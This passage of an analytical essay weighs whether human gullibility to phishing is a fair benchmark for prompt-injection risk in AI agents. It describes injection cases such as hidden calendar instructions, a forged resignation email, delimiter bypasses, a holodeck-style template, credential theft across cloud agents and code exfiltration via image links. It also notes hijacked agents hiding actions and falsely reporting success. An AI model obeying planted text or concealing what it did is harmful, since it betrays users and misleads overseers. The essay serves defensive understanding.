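# Whether human susceptibility to manipulation is a fair benchmark for AI prompt-injection risk

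## What prompt injection is and how it came to be compared with human gullibility

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. The text can be in an email, a web page, a calendar invitation or a shared document, and the attacker needs no access to the software. Developers have known of the weakness since 2022, and nobody has found a complete fix. In June 2026 a researcher from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). A month later Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that had broken AI agents within ten days.

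People also fall for deceptive messages, and writers on prompt injection have compared the two weaknesses almost from the start. They have done so for different purposes, and much of the current disagreement comes from confusing those purposes.

### From language model to agent

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT further, so that the likely continuation of a question is a useful answer. The model itself only produces text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it browse the web, send messages, spend money or change files for a user. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a request to open the inbox, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues, perhaps with another request, until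 the task is done.

Suppose a user called Marta asks her agent to summarise the morning's email. The software combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools (read email, send email, edit calendar) and Marta's request into one text. The model continues that text with a call to the email tool, and the software fetches nine messages and pastes them in below the request. Eight are ordinary, but the ninth, a garden centre's newsletter, ends with an instruction in white letters on a white background. The instruction is for any AI assistant handling the message to add the spring bulb sale to the calendar for Saturday before writing the summary.

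Marta would not see that sentence if she opened the newsletter. The model receives it as text like the rest, phrased as a request involving a tool it has, so it next produces a call to the calendar tool. The software carries out the call because it has the right format and Marta has given the agent access to her calendar. Marta then receives the summary, which is accurate. On Saturday her phone reminds her of a bulb sale.

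The damage here is one stray calendar entry because the garden centre wanted nothing more, but the same mechanism can do more harm. In *Prompt injection*, a running series of blog posts, the developer Willison (2025) described a case in November 2023 where the planted sentence tells the assistant to forward all of the user's email to a stranger and then delete it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the model and only leaves text where the model will come across it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the application.

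### Instructions and data in one stream

The newsletter's sentence can act as a command because instructions and data reach the model as a single stream of text. Software converts Marta's request and the garden centre's newsletter into one long list of numbers, and the model computes a plausible continuation of that list. Willison showed in May 2023 that putting punctuation marks around the untrusted text helps little. In his example, a developer told the model to summarise whatever stood between the marks. The attacker left the marks intact, wrote some praise of owls, made the job look finished by adding a line that resembled a summary ("Owls are great!"), and then asked for a poem about a panda, which the model wrote.

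Newer systems label text more thoroughly, with tags that mark each passage as coming from the developer, the user, the model itself or an outside tool, and developers train models to give outside text no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how several models internally represent the source of a passage. They found that a passage's style affects this representation more than its tag does, so models tend to represent a line on a web page as a user's request if it is phrased like one.

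Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack that has a fix. In September 2022 the engineer Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to do so. Willison (2022) proposed the term the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's username directly into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database delete a table. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends the command with a blank in it and sends the username separately, so the database engine never runs the username as part of the command. Willison hoped at first that model makers could separate instructions from data in a similar way. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked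 extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how models then worked.

### The NCSC's "inherently confusable" deputy

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against the same analogy on 8 December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that parameterised queries stop SQL injection because a database handles instructions and data differently, so an engineer can enforce the difference. Inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'". In his account, detecting injections, training models to prioritise real instructions and marking which text is data are all attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection in the way that engineers fixed SQL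 injection.

David C instead compared prompt injection to the "confused deputy", a program that has more privileges than the person using it and that this person induces to misuse them. Suppose a company's print service can read every file on the network. A clerk who isn't allowed to open the payroll can get a copy by asking the service to print it. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making the print service check the clerk's permissions before it opens a file. David C argued that a language model is "inherently confusable", because no such check can reliably separate the user's wishes from a stranger's once both are in the text.

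The practical advice follows from that word "inherently". Developers should assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the model can use any tool the model can use, and should limit those tools with controls that do not depend on the model. He cites a simple rule, from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, that a model processing a party's text should keep only that party's privileges. An agent would then lose access to sensitive tools while reading mail from strangers. If the remaining risk is still too high, he wrote, a language model may not suit the job. He feared a repeat of the years around 2010, when SQL had spread through the web faster than the remedy for SQL injection. The Record lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that period.

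The security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan are less sure that the flaw is permanent. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2026), they call prompt injection unsolvable in today's models, but add that researchers do not yet know how much of the problem is inherent and how much comes from the way developers train the models. If training is the cause, agents may in time become much harder to fool than people are, but if the weakness is permanent, users will have to decide how much of it to tolerate.

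### Social engineering, phishing, dark patterns and jailbreaks

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into an action that serves the attacker. The security site WeLiveSecurity describes it as psychological manipulation that gets the victim to hand over information or install malicious software. In phishing, its most common form, the attacker poses as a bank, a colleague or a delivery firm by email, text message or phone. A dark pattern is a related but milder tactic, an interface designed to steer users into a choice they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box that adds paid insurance to a plane ticket. The designer is usually a seller rather than a criminal, and every word on the page may be true. AI agents that shop or book travel also encounter dark patterns.

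A single email can contain both phishing and prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign analysed by the security firm Barracuda, which did not say how widespread it was. The email included a password-protected attachment and gave the reader the password. It also contained instructions, hidden from the reader, that could make the reader's AI assistant summarise the message as legitimate or urgent and so help the attacker deceive the reader. Attackers hide such instructions using invisible text, zero-width characters and other methods.

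Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking, and Willison (2024) wrote a post to distinguish them. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety filters built into a model, as when a user coaxes a chatbot into giving a recipe for napalm by asking for it as a grandmother's bedtime story. Prompt injection targets an application that mixes trusted instructions with untrusted text, and in the indirect kind the user is the victim. A filter that looks for dangerous topics will not catch it, because the request itself may be harmless. "Forward the latest sales figures" is a legitimate instruction from the sales director but theft when a stranger sends it. The techniques overlap, since a trick that gets past a model's safety training may also get past its defences against injection. But injection, rather than jailbreaking, invites comparison with a deceived employee, who has legitimate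 access and acts in good faith on an order from the wrong person.

### How the comparison with people took hold

Pixel Envy's *Prompt Injection Attacks Against GPT-3*, a response to Willison's first posts, compared prompt injection to the tricks callers use on call-centre staff to get a customer's address or card number. In October 2023, Willison wrote that language models are "gullible" and that their makers need them to stay that way, because a model is useful only to the extent that it follows the instructions in its input. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* reports that some experts consider the attack closer to social engineering than to SQL injection, because it uses plain language rather than malicious code.

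The comparison reached a much wider public through OpenAI's web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Launched in October 2025, it has an agent mode in which the model clicks and types in the user's own browser. Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) reports that, within weeks of the launch, several security researchers had shown that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could change the agent's behaviour. On 22 December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a security update. The company had trained a model to attack its own agent, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for success. The attacking model drafted an injection, received a simulated record of how the agent would respond, and revised the draft several times before settling on it. In one demonstration, it planted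 an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks it had found and released the improved version to all Atlas users. At the end of its post about this work, the company described prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it was optimistic that a fast cycle of finding and fixing attacks could keep reducing the risk. It also said its goal was for users to be able to trust the agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". The technology site The Decoder called the comparison with scams misleading.

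### Explanation, design and pass mark

The human comparison has three uses in this debate. The most common is to explain the attack. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a kind of social engineering specific to conversational AI and likens it to phishing, which gives a newcomer roughly the right picture. Explaining the attack this way doesn't imply any view about how often people or agents get fooled. Schneier and Raghavan also start with a person, a drive-through worker whom a customer tells to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. They then judge current models "far more gullible than people".

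Others use the comparison to guide the design of defences. Companies know that a good liar can fool their employees, and they have learned to limit what one fooled employee can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents, using the example of a customer-service system that caps the refunds a worker can give. A designer can put a similar cap on an agent without knowing how often such workers are fooled, or whether agents do better.

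Setting a pass mark is a much stronger use of the comparison. It treats the human baseline, the measured rate at which people are fooled in a stated task, as the maximum acceptable risk for an agent. To take invented figures, if 5 in 100 employees act on a fraudulent email in a test, an agent that obeys the planted instruction in 5 or fewer of 100 attempts would pass. Unlike the other two uses, this one requires that the two rates come from comparable tests, that a fooled agent do about as much harm as a fooled employee, and that people find the human rate acceptable rather than tolerate it for lack of anything better.

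OpenAI does not go this far in its December statement. It predicts that attacks will still succeed occasionally but doesn't specify how many successes are tolerable, and its goal is an agent comparable to an unusually careful colleague. Still, a reader can easily move from "people get scammed too" to "so this is good enough" without noticing. Hardly anyone denies that a planted instruction resembles a phishing email in some respects, and the NCSC and OpenAI both advise limiting what a fooled agent can do. The dispute is mainly over how well an agent must resist manipulation to be acceptable.

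## The case for judging AI agents by how often people are fooled

Suppose a housing association employs a clerk, Daniel, to handle emails from the builders and plumbers it hires. Every few weeks, an email says that a supplier has changed banks and wants future payments sent to a new account. Most of these requests are honest, but some come from thieves, and occasionally Daniel pays one. The association is considering giving the inbox to an AI agent. A consultant warns that instructions planted in an email could hijack the agent, and the director answers that people already trick Daniel.

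In its strongest form, the director's answer is an argument in four steps:

1. Someone or something has to do the job.
2. Attackers can manipulate the person who does it now.
3. The fair way to judge a risk is to compare it with the real alternative, rather than with an ideal in which no attack succeeds.
4. So an agent that does no worse than the person adds no risk.

Someone can accept this argument and still refuse every agent on the market if they believe, as Schneier and Raghavan do, that current models do much worse than people. The argument asks the association to count the money lost to Daniel's mistakes as well as the agent's, not to find fraud acceptable. If thieves succeed against Daniel in 4 of 100 attempts and against the agent in 2 (both figures are invented), the association would lose more money by rejecting the agent for being fooled at all.

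An agent that is never fooled may be impossible anyway. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes two situations that look identical to an agent, one where the request is legitimate and one where an attacker has forged the same evidence. The agent will act equally often in both, so making it more suspicious stops more attacks only by also blocking more legitimate requests. Checks such as asking the user can settle particular cases, but each kind of check covers only some of the claims an attacker could invent. Daniel has the same problem whenever he can't verify a supplier's email, which gives the director some reason to judge him and the agent by the same standard.

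### Demsetz's "nirvana approach"

Demsetz (1969) made the economic case for judging by the real alternative. In *Information and Efficiency*, he criticized writers on public policy for what he called the "nirvana approach", which was to compare existing institutions with an ideal, find a gap, and conclude that the institutions were inefficient. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes the passage in which he recommends a "comparative institution approach" instead, meaning a choice between arrangements that could actually exist. An ideal can still serve as a yardstick for every practical option, and the best option is the one likely to come closest to it. The association's board can therefore use an inbox that no thief can exploit as its yardstick, as long as it measures Daniel against it too.

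Demsetz listed three fallacies that tempt people who compare existing arrangements with an ideal: "the grass is greener", "the free lunch" and "people could be different". A board that keeps Daniel because it assumes one training course will make him immune to fraud commits something like the third. But a board that buys the agent because of a sales demonstration commits the first. Conversable Economist describes the choice as one between existing arrangements and a new, untested set, and here the agent is the untested option.

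Announcing such a comparison is also easier than making it. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, finds it ironic that Demsetz, two years before he attacked the nirvana approach, published a theory of property rights that claimed to compare institutions but analysed only one. Anyone who responds to news of a hijacked agent with "people get fooled too", without having measured both agents and people, makes the same mistake.

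### Marginal risk in AI policy

In AI policy, the same idea is called marginal risk, the difference in risk between a new system and a chosen baseline. It came up early in the debate over open models, which anyone can download. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) describes the "critical question" as how much risk these models add compared with closed models or older technology. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues built a framework for answering that question, but found that existing research was insufficient to answer it for misuses such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

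The housing association's case is closer to the one that *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) discusses, in which an organisation replaces an existing process with an AI system. *MARIA* defines marginal risk as R(new) − R(baseline), where R is a list of scores for performance, reliability, safety, security, fairness, privacy, compliance, cost and resilience. One system beats another only if it is no worse on every dimension the evaluators have selected and better on at least one. Being "no worse" in this sense requires much more than a matching fraud rate. If the agent is cheaper than Daniel and equally hard to defraud, but leaks more of the tenants' data, the two are "incomparable" and the evaluators have more work to do.

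Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people know little about the baseline. Organisations treat an existing process as acceptable because it has caused no major failure or because nothing better exists, and they seldom quantify its risks. Some resist tracking the accuracy of their human reviewers even when they easily could. So the director may not know how often Daniel pays a thief. The framework tries to avoid this problem by comparing outputs that evaluators can observe without knowing the right answers. That suits scoring grant applications better than detecting fraud, since a payment to a thief looks much like any other until the real supplier complains.

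The choice of baseline matters. European transport regulation has a rule called GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, a higher bar than typical performance. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) describe the rule in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* and list human performance among the baselines open to AI developers, along with earlier models and competitors' models. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that shifting baselines can produce a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk climbs undetected. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*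 raises a similar worry about developers who count the riskiest models already available as part of the baseline.

The human comparison has an advantage here because a bad agent last year does not lower the standard set by Daniel's record. The advantage lasts only if evaluators keep using that record as the benchmark, since once agents run most inboxes, the real alternative to a new agent will be an old agent.

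The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* rejects the concept of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems, since each developer can point to the danger that others already create. That is a fair objection when developers compare themselves with competitors, who carry on regardless. It has less force against the director, whose plan would replace Daniel's mistakes with the agent's.

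### The argument in use

In his May 2024 essay *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security), Schneier asked whether anyone could trust an email assistant that an outsider can trick. A commenter signing as Bob asked the same question about a human assistant. He answered that people generally trust their assistants but verify their work, and that technology "just needs to appear to be nearly as good as people". This is a weaker standard than the one in the director's argument, which requires the technology to actually be as good as people.

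Another commenter, Jay, objected that checking everything an assistant does defeats the purpose of having one. If an outsider told his assistant to send over the three most important recent emails and erase all trace of the exchange, Jay expected that the assistant would at worst ask him to confirm. He expected a good one to report the incident to the company's security staff without his hearing of it. Schneier then replied to Bob, agreeing that both kinds of assistant will make mistakes. He added that it matters how often they do so and also "whether they make the same kinds of mistakes". He wrote that people have had millennia to learn how human assistants go wrong, while AI assistants are new and still changing.

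His point weakens Bob's comparison because people design their checks around the mistakes they know. Daniel's manager might look twice at an urgent request for a large sum, but has no habit of checking for white text on a white background, because Daniel can't see it and so is never fooled by it. Two assistants can therefore make the same number of mistakes and cost their employer very different amounts.

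Two years later, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News (2026) remarked that humans are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in the form of social engineering. Another user replied that this is a serious problem and the reason "we remove humans from these systems whenever possible". A third added that where people remain, their employers use controls to limit the damage they can do. Both replies accept the comparison and treat it as a reason for more protection.

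Researchers raised this argument in the published review of *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes TrickyArena, a set of four mock websites (a shop, a health portal, a streaming service and a news site) with 14 manipulative features that researchers can switch on and off. One adds a warranty to the shopping basket without notice. Another hides the button for refusing a free trial behind "more options". Six web agents fell for a single feature 41% of the time on average. The reviewers recommended the paper but listed the lack of a human baseline as a concern. If people fall for these designs at roughly the same rate, they wrote, the problem is still "certainly important" but "perhaps less concerning".

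Ersoy and colleagues agreed that a human baseline would help, but they could not borrow one from earlier studies because those studies used different designs, interfaces and tasks. To measure their own, they would have had to recruit participants who matched the census on education, age, employment and internet use, and conceal the study's purpose, since people who are looking for tricks behave differently. They left that for future work. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether 41% is better or worse than a person would do on the same pages. The reviewers were still right to say "perhaps", because a user who pays for an unwanted warranty has lost the money whether or not other shoppers would have done the same.

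Hardly anyone argues under their own name that an agent fooled as often as a person needs no further protection. Bob comes closest. OpenAI uses prompt injection's similarity to social engineering to guide design. *Phishing for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an experiment in which Ang Li and colleagues at Columbia University used Reddit posts to lure shopping agents to a malicious website. Every agent they tested handed over credit card details in all ten trials. The article comments that phishing fools humans too, and that programming agents to resist it looks easier than training most people to. It predicts that agents will make online interactions safer in the long term, but only because they will be designed to resist manipulation.

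### Which person is the alternative?

The director compares the agent with "the person who does it now", and that person can be better or worse protected. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an untrained clerk pays 10 out of 100 fraudulent requests and a trained one pays 4. If the trained clerk's manager also calls the supplier on a known number before changing any bank details, the office pays only 1. An agent working alone pays 4. The agent does better than the untrained clerk and as well as the trained one, but it pays four times as many fraudulent requests as the office that calls the supplier.

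By Demsetz's reasoning, the association should base its pass mark on how the office actually runs. Schneier and Raghavan describe an ordinary fast-food worker as protected by layers: instincts about what seems off, social norms and memories of who has cheated before, and workplace procedures such as getting a manager's approval. A volunteer answering phishing questions alone at a screen lacks much of this protection, so a pass mark based on such volunteers may be too lenient for an agent that will work in a company.

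The phone call can also protect the agent. If the manager would keep making it, the association should compare Daniel plus the call with the agent plus the call. Chen and colleagues make this kind of comparison in their own example, in which two people score each application and a third steps in if the scores differ by more than a set amount. When an organisation proposes to replace one of the two scorers with a language model, Chen and colleagues ask whether the new human–AI system is riskier than the old human one, rather than whether the model is as good as a scorer.

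For private users, the human baseline often favours the agent. A pensioner who handles email alone at home has nobody to ring the bank for them, and may already have lost money to scammers twice. An agent that would increase the risk of fraud in a well-run accounts office could reduce it for that pensioner.

### Replacement or addition

If Daniel leaves and the agent takes over, one target replaces another, but many agents work alongside a person. Marta, whose agent obeyed a hidden sentence in the garden centre's newsletter, still reads email herself and can still fall for ordinary phishing. Before she had the agent, the hidden sentence could do nothing to her. In *Prompt Injection and the Rise of Agentic Risk*, the security company KnowBe4 writes of this situation that the "attack surface has doubled". KnowBe4 sells training against phishing, so it has an interest in saying this, but simple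 arithmetic supports the claim in some cases.

Suppose an attacker has a 4% chance of fooling Marta and, independently, a 4% chance of fooling her agent. If the agent has taken over the job completely, the attacker's chance remains 4%. If the attacker can try both and needs to fool only one, the chance is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or nearly 8%, so adding an agent as reliable as its user almost doubles the risk. But if every payment needs the consent of both, the attacker has to fool both, and the chance drops to 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%. These differences come entirely from the agent's role, since its own chance of being fooled is 4% in all three cases.

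The 0.16% figure is too low when fooling the agent also helps to fool Marta, as it often does. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) describes a weakness that researchers at the security firm Permiso disclosed. When a user asked ChatGPT to summarise a web page, content hidden in the page could make phishing links and fake warnings appear in ChatGPT's answer. A user who would have distrusted the page may well trust the summary.

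Agents also do jobs that nobody would otherwise do. No one pays an assistant to read 200 web pages before buying a kettle, but an agent will do it in minutes, and somebody could plant an instruction in any of those pages. In such cases, the premise that someone or something has to do the job is false. Without the agent, Marta would look at three pages and buy a kettle, so nearly all the risk from the other 197 is new. A better kettle may still be worth that risk, but how easily human assistants are fooled is irrelevant to whether it is.

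### No worse at what?

Even with the right person as the baseline, "no worse" can refer to how often attacks succeed or to how much damage they do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more extra deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Similarly, an agent that is fooled as often as Daniel can still do more damage if it can empty an account from which he could pay only small bills, or if one email works on thousands of copies of the same model.

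The rate at which agents are fooled and the damage that results can move in opposite directions. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested agents on scams that escalate over several steps, then added prompt injection. Most models became more vulnerable on a percentage measure, with GPT-5.4 rising from 18.1% to 68.8%, yet most of them lost less money. The loss for one small model, Qwen3-8B, fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891. The injected instructions cut the scam short because the agent either quickly paid a small amount or refused altogether, so the scam never reached the large sums. Someone who looked only at the rate would conclude that injection had made these attacks worse for the victim.

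The same experiment showed that resisting scams and resisting injection are separate abilities. Social engineering alone fooled GPT-6 16.9% of the time, among the lowest rates of the models tested, but adding injection raised that to 42.5%. For Claude Opus 4.6, adding injection lowered the rate from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the model noticed the injection and became more cautious. An agent that matches Daniel on fake invoices may therefore do much worse on an email with a planted instruction, so a pass mark has to cover both.

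### From comparison to excuse

The director is right that a successful attack on an agent is not enough to show that people should do the job instead, because attacks on people succeed too. Critics of agents can overlook this. A critic who would keep the agent out has to say how the inbox would be handled without it.

Daniel's weakness doesn't by itself excuse the agent's. If thieves take £40,000 a year through Daniel and would take the same through the agent, the agent adds no risk, but the association still loses £40,000 a year. It has put up with Daniel's mistakes partly because a software update can't make a clerk harder to fool. But the agent's developer can retrain it, and the association can take away its power to change bank details. Ziosi and colleagues describe a long-standing rule in safety engineering that organisations must reduce risks until they are "As Low As Reasonably Practicable".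 Under that rule, the association would have to make a cheap fix even if the agent already did better than Daniel. Demsetz's method gives the same answer, because the agent with the fix is also a real alternative.

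## The case that scale, tool access and the nature of the attack break the comparison

The director's argument measures risk only by how often thieves succeed. Critics object on three grounds, which they tend not to separate. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one will probably work on the others. A fooled agent can act at once, across every account it can reach. And agents fall for things that no person would. Any of these could be true while the other two were false. If the association used a model that nobody else used, the first objection would not apply, but a fooled agent could still empty the bank account. If the agent could only draft replies for Daniel to send, its access would hardly matter, but it might still be fooled by text that would fool no person.

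### Clones of the same individual

A well-known statement of the point about copies appears on the forum Hacker News. In May 2025 a user called chillax posted a link there to Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*. The article reports that one hidden comment could make Duo, the AI assistant of GitLab, a site where programmers store and review code, leak private source code.

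In the discussion below the link, danpalmer wrote that nobody is likely to fix prompt injection, and that people should think of it like "insider risk from employees". A company can't guarantee that its staff will never click on a phishing email, so it trains them, combines several defences and accepts that some trust is unavoidable. LegionMammal978 replied that a model is more like "a bunch of clones of the same individual", all of whom will fall for the same trick until someone updates the model.

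A third user, thaumasiotes, objected that a model's output is partly random. In most chatbots and agents, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software usually draws one at random, so two copies can react differently to the same email. Several users then argued about whether fixing the seed, the number that determines the draws, makes the output repeatable, but this hardly matters here because the attacker doesn't choose the victim's seed. LegionMammal978 gave a better answer to the objection, which was that the same input gives the same distribution of outputs. If a message hijacks the attacker's own copy in six trials out of ten, it should hijack other people's copies about as often.

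But thaumasiotes pointed out that attacks on people work like this too. The attacker writes one message and emails it to everyone, and "it's called phishing". The same user recalled that the security firm NCC Group used to advise customers against including phishing in their security tests because it succeeded 100% of the time. That figure presumably counts the tests in which at least one employee fell for the email, so it can't be compared with the share of attempts that fool an agent. The reply is still a good one, because a message that fools only 5% of its targets will have many victims if it reaches enough of them, whether they are people or agents.

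The reply doesn't rebut the point about rehearsal. As the user Retr0id wrote, an attacker can test a message against a particular model out of the victim's sight, and keep refining it until it works 99% of the time. A thief can't rehearse on Daniel and could only practice on other clerks, but each of them might report the attempt, and their reactions are only a rough guide to his.

The best measurements come from a public contest analysed in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models by writing text for a fixed spot in an email, a web page or a code file. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action without mentioning it in its answer to the user. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending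 on the model. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. On the Claude and GPT models, these attacks worked again on the same model at least half the time.

This largely settles the dispute about randomness. Only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. If luck had decided which ones, the reruns on that model would also have succeeded about 0.5% of the time, but they succeeded 50% of the time. Success depends mostly on the message, and an attacker who has found a good one can use it again. LegionMammal978's "every time" is too strong, however, since half the reruns on Opus 4.5 failed.

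The reruns repeated the original scenario exactly, whereas a real attacker's message would reach a different inbox each time. Some attacks still work when the setting changes. One participant wrote a template that told the agent it was inside a simulation, like the holodeck in *Star Trek*, and gave it a fake control panel. With small changes of wording, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Most attacks transfer less well. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyses an earlier contest, describes most of them as closely tailored to one model and one task.

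Using several companies' models gives some protection, but perhaps not much. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 attacks in the sample that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks rarely transferred in the other direction, and none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to the next, which may exaggerate the overlap. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites research suggesting that models represent the world more similarly as they get larger, in which case they would also share more weaknesses.

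Shared weaknesses also undermine the common safeguard of having a second reviewer. If Daniel misses something odd about an invoice, a second clerk may spot it, because different people miss different things. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can all fail on the same input, so a second agent may add little. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* addresses a different problem, agents that start to misbehave in the middle of a task, but similarly recommends monitoring an agent with a different model, ideally from a different family.

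One message can also reach many agents without being sent to each of them. On 4 December 2026, the news site The Hacker News reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had been returning error messages containing instructions for AI agents to hand over details from the user's computer. Any agent that encountered the error would have read the same instructions. The company called this a security countermeasure and said it would stop.

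Being identical has one advantage, partly implied by the word "until" in the clones comparison. A developer who finds a fix can give it to every copy overnight, while no training course can change a whole workforce that quickly. But the fix may be narrow. Another user in the thread complained that GitLab had blocked two of the routes by which data could leave without fixing the underlying weakness.

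Researchers could test the clones argument by taking phishing emails that have each fooled one clerk and sending them to other clerks, then taking injections that have each hijacked one copy of an agent and trying them on other copies. A phishing email that has worked once is also better than average, so some of the jump in the contest would probably appear with people too. If the emails fool the next clerk as reliably as the injections hijack the next copy, copying adds nothing peculiar to AI. If the emails' success rate falls back to a few per cent while the injections' rate stays near 50%, LegionMammal978 is right.

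### What a fooled agent can reach

The second objection is that agents have broad access, and it would hold even if every agent ran on its own model. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* raises the concern that a browser agent can do much of what its user can, including moving money and deleting files, so one successful injection can have broad consequences. Some agents can also see more than any one employee does. Few firms would let a new assistant read every conversation of 20 employees, but the security company IronCore Labs describes a firm where an agent has that access, including to emails, Slack messages and transcripts of video calls.

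An attacker who hijacks one agent can also use it to reach others. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a toolkit for setting up agents on Amazon's AgentCore cloud service gave each agent permissions across the customer's whole account by default, instead of only the parts it needed. Unit 42 called this "Agent God Mode". ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) summarises an attack on the same service by researchers at Zenity Labs. They tricked one publicly accessible agent into fetching its own temporary credentials from an internal address and passing them on. With those credentials, they could reach every other agent in the same account and region, read private conversations, and alter the agents' long-term memories to make the hijacking last.

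Only the first step of that attack deceived a model. Everything after it was ordinary theft with stolen credentials, and an employee with the same permissions would have been just as valuable a target. The main reply to the access objection is that people have wide access too. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies the methods of personnel security to AI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by misusing legitimate access, and notes that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". System administrators and finance directors have long been able to ruin their employers. KnowBe4 quotes Verizon's 2026 data breach report, which found that 62% of breaches involve people. That figure confirms that people are a serious weakness, but it doesn't measure how much a thief gains by fooling one person compared with one agent.

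Sometimes an agent uses access that belongs to a person. Rebholz's *PromptFix* describes a February 2026 exercise in which Anthropic's red team, the staff who attack the company to test its defences, emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt. The colleague pasted it into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the team obtained the colleague's cloud credentials. It is hard to say whether this should count towards the human error rate or the agent's.

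Even with equal permissions, an agent would differ from Daniel in how fast it can act and how long its mistake stays hidden. Daniel has to fill in forty forms to make forty payments, and he or a colleague may become suspicious after the first few. An agent can make all forty in one task. Daniel also remembers what he did and may mention the odd request to someone, whereas a hijacked agent may report that everything went well. This is why the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed rewarded concealment. Most agents keep a record of their actions, but the researchers consider these logs too long and complex for users to inspect effectively.

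Employers can do something about all of this. Willison wrote that the GitLab leak followed a familiar pattern in which an assistant that could read private information also read untrusted text and had a way to send data out. The planted instruction made Duo include an image whose web address contained the stolen code, and the user's browser sent the code out when it tried to load the image. Removing any one of these three conditions would have stopped the theft. The access objection therefore applies strongly to agents as many companies now set them up, and much less to an agent that can only propose a change of bank details.

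To find out how much of the objection holds, someone would have to record the loss per successful deception, and the time before anybody noticed, for people and agents in the same job. If agents lose more only because their employers gave them more access, the remedy is to remove the extra access, and the human comparison can still be fair. If they still lose more with exactly Daniel's permissions, agents are riskier than people at the same error rate. If employers give agents less access than clerks, the objection counts in the agents' favour.

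### The drive-through worker

The remaining objection concerns what it takes to fool an agent. Schneier and Raghavan make the fullest case for it in an essay on the blog Schneier on Security. They describe a drive-through customer who demands the contents of the cash drawer. The worker won't hand them over, and they ask what protects even an overworked employee from a trick that works on language models.

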